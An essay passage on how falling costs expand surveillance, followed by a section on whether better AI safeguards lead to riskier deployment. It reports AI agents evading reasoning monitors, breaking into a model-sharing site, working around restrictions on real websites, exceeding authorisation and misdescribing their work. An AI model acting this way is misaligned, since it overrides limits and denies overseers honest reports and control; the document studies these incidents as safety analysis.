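| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location records from a phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

These totals leave out equipment and the hours agents spend reviewing what they collect. Someone has to read a month of GPS positions, so the true cost gap was smaller than the table shows. Software that reads the records also removes much of the cost of that review.

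Bankston and Soltani drew on the law professor Harry Surden's argument that expense can protect people much as a legal right does. They proposed that if a new technique cuts the cost of tracking someone to a tenth or less, courts should treat its use as a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy. American judges use that standard to decide whether the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, applies. Under the proposed rule, tracking by beeper would not be a violation, since it costs a little over a third as much as following someone with five cars. Tracking by GPS would count as one, because a month of tracking by beeper costs nearly 300 times as much.

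They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. It could also miss gradual change. Three successive fourfold cuts make a technique 64 times cheaper, but none of the cuts is tenfold. The test also doesn't account for how often the police use the tool, which depends on elasticity. Going from five cars to a GPS tracker cuts the cost by a factor of 770, which would multiply use by about 28 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 770 at an elasticity of one.

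### Did use follow price?

In January 2012, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jones* that fixing a GPS tracker to a suspect's car was a search. The FBI's general counsel, Andrew Weissmann, said afterwards that the bureau had switched off about 3,000 trackers. Bankston and Soltani note that in many cases teams of six to eight agents took over the tracking.

Those teams could not have done most of the trackers' work. An FBI agent works about 2,600 hours a year, so keeping five agents on one suspect around the clock takes about 17. Following 3,000 suspects that way would take about 50,000 agents, and the bureau had fewer than 14,000. Agents could have followed some suspects for only part of the day, and some trackers may have been on cars of little interest. Even so, most of the tracking must have been additional surveillance that the FBI would never have done by car.

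A geofence warrant orders a company to list the phones that were inside a given area at a given time, so the police can start with a place and find the people who were there. Google disclosed in 2021 that it had received 982 of these warrants from American authorities in 2018, 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020. The price of a request probably changed little in those years, but knowledge of the tool spread. Lack of awareness often limits the use of a cheap technique at first.

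Google then ended the growth. According to the privacy site I Am Not the Product, it moved users' location histories from its own servers to their phones and stopped answering geofence warrants in 2025. Other companies still hold such data, so the police may have taken some requests to them.

Licence-plate readers are cameras that record every passing car. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the records site MuckRock collected figures from 173 American agencies, which scanned 2.5 billion plates in 2016 and 2017. About 99.5 per cent of the scans were of vehicles that the police had no reason to look for. By 2025 Flock Safety, a large supplier of these cameras, was advertising more than 20 billion scans a month. That is nearly 200 times the earlier monthly rate, but Flock's network covers thousands more places and includes private customers, so the growth per police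 force was much smaller.

Police face scanning has grown quickly in Britain, where forces publish more about it. They scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than double the 2023 figure, according to Biometric Update's *London police can use live facial recognition 10 times a week*. Searches comparing still pictures with the national database of custody photographs rose from 138,720 in 2023 to 252,798 in 2024. In 2026, London's main force scanned almost as many faces in less than ten months as all British forces had in 2024.

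All these counts rose after the price fell, but falling prices do not explain why some places bought more than others. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition technology, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area. Every prefecture could buy from the same suppliers, so the difference in purchases came mainly from motive.

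The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that weather that makes protest more likely led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. This evidence is indirect, since those places may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. If the effect is real, local officials learned that surveillance reduces unrest, which gave them a reason to keep buying the technology.

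### "Only a machine looks at the data"

In 2005 Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended American intelligence agencies in the *Washington Post* by arguing that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He reasoned that a computer is not sentient, and that having one sift the data first keeps most of the data from reaching an intelligence officer.

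London's facial recognition cameras support this argument. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and compares it with a watchlist. If there is no match, nobody learns that a particular shopper walked past. The software deletes the numbers at once and blurs the face on the officers' screens, according to High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

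The argument is much weaker when the machine stores the data it collects. A licence-plate reader that stores every journey lets an officer look up any driver months later, including drivers nobody was interested in when the camera recorded them. Google stored location histories that no employee read until the company received a warrant.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor, accepted much of Posner's premise but drew the opposite conclusion. American courts had often held that people lose their privacy in anything they hand to a third party, such as a phone company. In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Tokson argued that most of this information passes only through automated equipment. If handling by a machine is not a loss of privacy, customers do not give up their privacy by using the machine, and the police should still need a warrant to see the data.

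Tokson's reply protects data held by companies, but it helps less when the machine belongs to the police. If a scan that no human sees does no harm, then a billion such scans do no harm either, and Posner's argument sets no limit on scanning. If each scan does a little harm, for example by making people warier of going to a protest, the total harm depends on the number of scans. Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch and often attends protests, raised the worry about protests in the London case.

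In a 2007 case about GPS, Posner wrote that new technology allowed "wholesale surveillance" that had previously been too expensive. He thought it was premature to rule that mass tracking of cars could never count as a search merely because it was an efficient alternative to hiring 10 million more police officers.

### "The system is now accurate"

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has made the most detailed case that better accuracy justifies more use of facial recognition. Its system, with cameras usually mounted on a van, alerts officers when the similarity between a passing face and one on the watchlist reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer wanted people but flags more innocent ones.

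*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), done for the National Physical Laboratory, is the main test. Mansfield's team sent volunteers through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, then checked the video against lists that included them. At its default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, compared with one in 1,000 for older software on shorter lists. At a threshold of 0.64, it produced no false alerts.

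That last result means only that errors were too rare to appear among the volunteers in the test. On the street, the Met has used 0.64 at every deployment in 2026, and its officers have still confirmed false alerts.

Mansfield also found that the false alert rate rises with the length of the watchlist. At a match threshold of 0.6, a list of 1,000 faces gave one false alert in 60,000 passers-by, a tenth of the rate for a list of 10,000. The Met's lists held about 16,800 faces in January 2026 and 18,500 in October. Longer lists offset part of an accuracy gain even when the number of scans stays the same.

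Suppose a better system cuts false alerts from one in 1,000 scans to one in 10,000, and the police respond by scanning 20 times as many faces. If they used to scan 100,000 faces, they now scan two million. False alerts double from 100 to 200, even though each scan is a tenth as likely to produce one.

Something close to this has happened in London. The Metropolitan Police's record for 2020 shows about 13,200 faces scanned and eight alerts, seven of them false. In 2025 the force scanned more than 3.5 million faces, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, and had 12 false alerts, according to its own *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The error rate fell by a factor of about 150, but the number of scans rose by a factor of about 265, so on this measure alone the growth in scanning more than offset the fall in the error rate. The 2020 figure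 is small and the pandemic cut that year short, but a few more or fewer errors would not change the fact that scanning grew very fast.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment up to 16 October, and the totals from its 295 entries can be compared with those for 2025.

| | 2025 | 1 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | About 3.5 million | 4.65 million |
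| Arrests | 1,010 | 1,496 |
| False alerts | 12 | 17 |
| Faces scanned per false alert | About 290,000 | About 270,000 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | About 3,500 | About 3,100 |

Accuracy hardly changed between the two years, so false alerts grew roughly in line with scans. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 5.9 million scans and 21 or 22 false alerts. Each face passing a camera counts as a scan, so a commuter who walks past on ten days is counted ten times.

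Seventeen false alerts in nine and a half months is a very small number for a police force, and none of the 12 in 2025 led to an arrest. By the Metropolitan Police's count, arrests rose from 540 in 2024 to almost 1,500 in less than ten months of 2026. Some of those arrested were wanted for rape or domestic abuse. If false alerts are the only harm, the expansion has been worthwhile, but the disagreement is about other harms. About half of the roughly 2,900 alerts in 2026 ended without an arrest, and the cameras checked several million people whom the police had no reason to suspect.

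A single false alert can also be serious. In February 2024, near London Bridge station, the system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted the match but still questioned him, demanded proof of identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met later paid a settlement.

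Errors do not fall evenly either. Eight of the ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025 were of Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the share of passers-by who were Black, which the force does not record. If the share was 40 per cent, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 80 times, and if it was half, about once in 18. About one in seven Londoners is Black, though the share is higher in some of the places where the vans park. Mansfield found more false alerts for Black volunteers at thresholds of 0.58 and below, and too few errors at higher thresholds to tell whether there was a difference.

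Officials have cited accuracy when announcing wider use of live facial recognition. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police published a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent and said it would be "scaling up". After the High Court upheld the force's policy in April 2026, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, cited a figure of 12 false alerts and urged Parliament not to over-regulate. The same announcement said the National Physical Laboratory had found the system accurate and balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the thresholds the force uses.

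This does not prove that accuracy caused the expansion, because the force also had a financial reason. In 2025 it planned to go from four deployments a week to as many as ten, to help cover the loss of 1,400 officers and 300 other staff, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts*. Its 2026 record averages about seven a week.

However, better accuracy lowered the police's costs as well as the harm per scan. When seven alerts in eight were false, officers had to check eight people to find one who was on the list. Now they check one, so each correct match costs less, and a force that was short of staff had good reason to use that saving.

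The next saving comes from using fixed cameras in place of vans. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, south London. They scanned more than 470,000 people over 24 operations, leading to 173 arrests and one false alert, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*. The force plans to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, freeing the vans for use elsewhere. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* presents the wider rollout as building on the Croydon pilot.

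A good record in one place can also make weaker claims seem more credible. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts with no errors, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At London's error rate, a force scanning that many faces would get no false alerts about half the time.

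The tool for searching the national database of custody photographs is a different product with a much worse record. The Home Office commissioned a test of it in winter 2023, alongside work to increase such searches significantly. Quinn reported in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that when the person searched for was not in the database, the tool wrongly offered a match for 5.5 per cent of Black people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 0.04 per cent of white people. Searches nearly doubled in the year after the test was ordered, so the expansion began before the result was known. Trained operators check the matches and should catch many of the errors, but they may miss some when the faces look very alike.

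Public support makes it politically easier for the police to use the cameras. The Met says that 80 per cent of Londoners are in favour, but Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported polling in which most Londoners had concerns, including errors, racial bias and privacy. Both can be true, since people may want the police to use cameras to catch violent offenders and still worry about being scanned.

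### "It replaces more intrusive searches"

Supporters of surveillance technology often compare it with what the police would otherwise do. Walking past a camera is much less unpleasant than being stopped and searched. Checking which phones were near a bank robbery may spare detectives from questioning everyone in the neighbourhood.

The break-even rule for replaced and added uses applies here. Suppose that without cameras the police would have needed ten street stops for each of the 1,496 people they arrested in 2026, or about 15,000 stops. Even if officers stopped someone after each of the 2,900 alerts, the cameras would have avoided about 12,000 stops by making 4.65 million scans, or about 385 scans for each stop avoided. Most people would probably accept that trade if the system deleted their data immediately.

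The assumption of ten stops favours the cameras, though. The people on the watchlist are mostly known to the police, who could look for them at home or wait until they come to police attention again. If a scan replaces a visit to one suspect's address, it spares nobody else an intrusion. Where cameras replace officers lost to budget cuts, they partly replace ordinary patrols, which do not check the identity of everyone they pass. Thompson has called the technology "stop and search on steroids", according to South West Londoner.

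Testing the argument that cameras replace stops, home visits and arrests would require comparing areas with and without the cameras, and nobody has published such a comparison. The FBI's 3,000 trackers are a reason for caution, because some replaced agents in cars but most were additional, as with the electronic tags in Florida.

### How courts have responded

All nine justices agreed in *Jones* that the police had carried out a search, but for different reasons. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching a device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito and three others objected to the 28 days of monitoring. Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He reasoned that only an unusually important case would have justified the large team of agents needed for such monitoring, and that the tracker had removed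 that limit. He still considered short-term monitoring on public roads acceptable.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police obtained 127 days of phone-location records on a robbery suspect without a full warrant. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that getting a week or more of such records is a search. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phone tracking was "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with older methods. The court counted this low cost as a reason to protect the records, though it did not adopt Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test.

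The latest ruling, *Chatrie v. United States*, came on 29 June 2026. Police had used a geofence warrant to Google to identify a bank robber, Okello Chatrie. The court held six to three that obtaining the location data was a search, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", which is close to Tokson's argument. Alito dissented, as his *Jones* opinion might have suggested, because the request covered only two hours.

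*Chatrie* therefore protects even brief location records, whose protection *Carpenter* had left uncertain. The ruling leaves important questions to the lower courts, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). Google had already stopped answering such warrants before the ruling, so it matters most for other companies that hold location data and for future surveillance tools.

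Requiring a warrant makes GPS tracking more expensive, but still far cheaper than following someone by car. If applying for a warrant takes ten hours of an agent's time, or $500, a month of GPS tracking costs $740 instead of $240, which is still about 250 times less than following someone with five cars. The protection comes from having to show a judge good reason to suspect someone. Like Sweden's rule on tagging, this requirement limits the added uses whatever the price.

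English law has been more permissive with face scanning. Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras. Their expert, the mathematician Martin Utley, calculated that the policy let officers choose almost any busy area of London. The High Court found the rules clear enough to be lawful. It did not decide whether scanning so many people was proportionate, because the claimants had not asked it to, and Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes how much that narrow challenge left unanswered. The 295 deployments in the force's 2026 record range from Uxbridge in the west to Romford in the east, and the stated purpose of 280 of them is "crime hotspot".

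### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

In February 2026, the US defence department and the AI company Anthropic were in a contract dispute that was partly about surveillance. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

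Dario Amodei explained the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He argued that if this was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up. The company did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work.

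Alito's argument about practical protection applies to reading data as well as to following people. The law professor Andrew Ferguson explains in Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* that apps sell identifiers and locations. A government that buys this data does not need a warrant. Until recently, the labour of making sense of so much data protected most people. *Chatrie* concerned data that police had obtained from a company by warrant, not data bought on the open market.

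The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product. The second point has some merit, because voters can remove a government but have no vote on a company's terms of service, which the company can change when it likes. On the first point, the two sides were partly discussing different things, because Amodei was concerned about surveillance that the law still allows.

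On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a military supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the defence department, and within days added wording barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using commercially bought personal data.

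The dispute produced no evidence that the department had used AI to monitor Americans, and nobody outside the government can count such uses. Google cut off geofence searches by changing where it stored data, and no agency could overrule that change. But the government could replace Anthropic with another supplier, so a restriction in one company's contract is effective only as long as the other companies want a similar one.

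## Does safer AI lead to riskier deployment?

Better safeguards on an AI system may lead its developer to release a more capable model than it would otherwise have risked, or to permit uses that it used to refuse. They may also lead customers to give the system more work and check less of it. The evidence comes mainly from developers' own rules and announcements and, for customers, from usage records that the developers hold, so much of it is self-reported.

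### Rules that tie release to safeguards

The largest AI developers have written rules about when they may release a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for abilities such as breaking into computers. A model at the High threshold could make existing kinds of severe harm easier to cause, and OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. A model at the Critical threshold could open up new kinds of severe harm, and it needs safeguards while it is still in development. A group of internal safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

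Under a rule that caps expected harm, better safeguards are meant to lead companies to release more dangerous models. Suppose a company accepts up to 10 units of expected harm from a release, and its safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the harm a model could do. It can release a model that would do 100 units of harm without safeguards. If the safeguards improve to prevent 95 per cent, it can release one that would do 200. Expected harm is 10 units in both cases, so releasing the more dangerous model offsets 100 per cent of the benefit of better safeguards, even though the company has followed its rule.

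The rule still prevents a backfire if the company measures the risk correctly and keeps the limit unchanged. But a mistake now causes more harm. If the improved safeguards actually prevent only 90 per cent of the harm, the 200-unit model causes 20 units of harm, twice the limit, whereas the older model would have stayed at 10.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations systematically underestimate risk, partly because they accept assurances that each component will rarely fail. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already worked well on a military tanker, although the two aircraft differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, a safeguard's success on one AI model is weak evidence that it will work on a more capable one.

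Developers can also move the limit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's rules let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other developers adopted them too.

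By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described the aim, for the world at large, as making sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Unlike a fixed limit on risk, this rule allows more risk when a model is worth more. The developer in Trammell's model also weighs benefits against costs, which is why safety work can raise the risk there. Anthropic's version counts benefits and harms to everyone, so it should allow less risk than a company would choose for profit alone, if the company estimates both fairly.

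### A pause, a release and a cancellation

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models in 2026 shows how these rules work in practice. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

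Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections the company had added, including stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's reasoning. OpenAI had also decided to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

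This is unusually direct evidence that safeguards can lead to a release. OpenAI held work back, said which protections were missing, added them and released the model. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and the company had other reasons to release. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If OpenAI would have released Astra in September anyway, the new safeguards only made the release safer. The pause makes it less likely that OpenAI would have done so, because the company lost weeks of work on its most important models.

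It is also hard to say whether Astra reduced total harm. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, customers would have to give Astra about twice as many tasks to cancel the gain. But OpenAI found Astra better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Weaker detection could therefore explain part of the fall in flags, although OpenAI also found improvements in other alignment tests.

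Safeguards can also make AI more expensive to use. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That added cost gives a company a small reason to run fewer tasks, which works against risk compensation. A cheap filter that prevented the same harm would not discourage use in this way.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Jain had the same concern about how the model described its work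 to users.

The cancellation is consistent with compensation, even though the company gave up a more capable product for safety. Compensation requires a developer that is holding back, and in 2024 critics of Trammell's model doubted that AI companies were. OpenAI was now keeping a stronger model off the market for safety reasons, and a technique that stopped the model from exceeding its instructions would probably have led straight to its release.

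OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If it passed the tests its predecessor had failed because of better alignment methods, then safety work led to the public release of a more capable model within seven weeks. That release would not necessarily have increased the risk, since the company may have held the successor to the same standard.

By contrast, Anthropic insisted in August, days before OpenAI described its pause, that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, Axios reported.

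On 9 October Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company called the impact minimal but said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

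Here the company fairly clearly cut back an activity because it learned that the activity was riskier than it had thought. A company that learns an activity is safer than it had thought may not expand it by the same amount. After an incident, a company has to show the public that it has acted, but it faces no similar pressure to loosen a rule after a quiet year. Suspending internet access in evaluations also costs much less than withdrawing a product from customers.

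### Loosening ChatGPT's restrictions

OpenAI has also linked safeguards to wider permitted uses. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious mental-health problems and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The company planned to bring back a more expressive personality within weeks and to allow erotica for verified adults in December.

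OpenAI published the supporting figures two weeks later in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 65 to 80 per cent less often in several kinds of mental-health conversation. It also estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

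If those reductions held up outside the company's tests, there would have to be 2.9 to 5 times as many sensitive conversations to bring the number of bad answers back to its old level. Looser restrictions were unlikely to cause that much growth, but they could also have changed the kind of conversations people had. A warmer chatbot may encourage lonely people to rely on it more, and a test of single replies would not detect harm that builds up over months.

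OpenAI introduced a warmer model with more choice of personality in November 2025, as planned. It postponed the adult feature, which depended on telling adults from children, from December to early 2026. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature with no new date.

Altman's statement is the most explicit claim of compensation by any AI company, but the reason he gave may not be the real one. Many users had complained about the restrictions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to lift them, and improved safety was the most presentable explanation. The delay gives his claim some support. If safety had been only an excuse, OpenAI could have launched the adult feature in December with weak age checks, but it held the feature back while the safeguard was not ready.

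Better safeguards can also help a company distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones more precisely, so it can permit more uses without increasing harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as high-risk. If the flags are accurate, most people can have fewer restrictions while the riskiest users have more.

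### Letting agents work without approval

Many AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, ask the user before they run a command or change a file, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic studied how often users do this with Claude Code, its programming agent, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users turned off all requests in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

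Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. This may be a reasonable way to supervise an agent, but it works only if users notice the problem before the agent does something they cannot undo.

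In these figures, delegation rises with experience. Users who found the agent unreliable probably gave up long before their 750th session, so people who trusted it from the start are overrepresented among experienced users. Experience is also not a measure of the agent's safety. Users may approve fewer actions individually because they have come to trust the agent, because the approval requests are tedious, or because they now give it easier tasks.

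In Anthropic's data, the longest 0.1 per cent of the agent's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases. If better models had been the main cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. The smooth rise fits growing trust or more ambitious projects at least as well as it fits better models.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard meant to let people check less. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic said that users had been approving 93 per cent of permission requests. In its tests, the reviewer missed 17 per cent of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

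Whether auto mode reduces harm depends on which habit it replaces. If a user had switched off all checks, all of every 100 dangerous actions would have gone through, and auto mode cuts that to 17. If a user had read every request carefully and caught 95 of every 100, auto mode raises the number that get through from 5 to 17. Switching to auto mode therefore prevents 83 dangerous actions by the first user and lets through 12 more by the second, so total harm rises only if at least about seven careful users switch for every careless one. Careful users may also work on the most sensitive systems, in which case fewer of them would need to switch for total harm to rise.

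A field experiment in recruitment provides independent evidence on whether better AI causes people to check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of different quality and asked them to assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and more often simply accepted its choice. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI.

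Because Dell'Acqua controlled the quality of the AI, the result shows that the better tool caused worse decisions, which is a backfire. But recruiters in a study have less at stake than a company whose agent could delete a customer database, and the problem would not arise with an AI good enough to need no human help. IIHS observed similar inattention among drivers of partly automated cars, though that study could not compare a safer system with a less safe one.

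### Utah's prescribing pilot

A public authority can also decide in advance how quickly to reduce human checks. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that on 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physicians' checks decrease as cases accumulate.

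| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The early stages provide enough evidence to detect frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for skin creams, but the same schedule would not suit drugs that can kill, for which a rate of one in 200 would be far too high.

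The state and the company set the schedule for checking before the pilot had any patients, so the fall in checking is not evidence of risk compensation by doctors or patients. The pilot could provide evidence later if Utah extends it to more dangerous drugs because of its results. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, which is less risky than starting a patient on a new one. The state has since extended permission from renewals to new prescriptions, but nothing published shows that it did so because of the results on renewals.

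Easier prescribing will probably also add patients. Many people never see a doctor about their acne, so only some of the AI's prescriptions will replace a visit. Here the added prescriptions may be mostly good, since more people get an effective treatment. The pilot's reviews cover the people who receive prescriptions and are likely to miss anyone whose skin complaint was a sign of another condition that a doctor would have noticed.

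### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the best safety figures of any AI system in wide public use. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its cars give more than half a million rides a week.

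Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance, so the distance travelled would have to rise 5.6-fold to cancel the gain. That calculation assumes that a person would have driven every replaced mile, but some passengers would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, and taxis also drive empty between passengers.

If Waymo's added miles would otherwise have caused no injury crashes, Waymo increases the total only if fewer than 18 of every 100 miles it drives replace human driving. If 50 of every 100 do, injury crashes fall by 64 per cent, and if 25 do, they fall by 28 per cent. Waymo is therefore unlikely to increase injury crashes, even though a large share of its miles may be added ones.

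Improvements in safety per mile explain little of Waymo's growth. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The total distance has since grown almost fivefold, while the advantage over human drivers has barely changed. But the extra miles made that advantage more certain, and a good record may have persuaded cities and passengers to accept more cars. Waymo also bought more vehicles and entered new markets, which it might have done with a somewhat worse record.

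Waymo has also moved onto harder roads. On 11 November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. An average over 270 million miles does not show how the cars behave in situations they rarely encounter, such as these closures.

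Ordinary drivers seldom face outside control like the freeway ban. The state can stop one risky use and leave the city service running. It can also act quickly because police see what the cars do on public roads. If an AI agent makes a similar mistake on a company's private network, there may be no witness outside the company.

### Choosing danger in a laboratory race

Waymo has no close rival in most of its cities, but developers of general-purpose AI compete directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested how people behave when they are racing a rival and speed is dangerous. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

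In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

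| Maximum risk | Share of unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner with that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 64 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 56 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 56 per cent | 51 per cent |

Players chose unsafe development more than half the time, even when they could lose everything they had earned by doing so. Those facing a maximum risk of 60 per cent chose it as often as those facing 90 per cent, and those facing 10 per cent chose it eight percentage points more often. If the 10 per cent group had behaved like the 60 per cent group, a winner's risk would have been 5.6 per cent instead of 6.4. The extra unsafe choices therefore offset only about 3 per cent of the reduction in risk from lowering the maximum from 60 to 10 per cent.

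Even that small response may not be real. The researchers planned only the two higher-risk groups at first and added the 10 per cent group later. About 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

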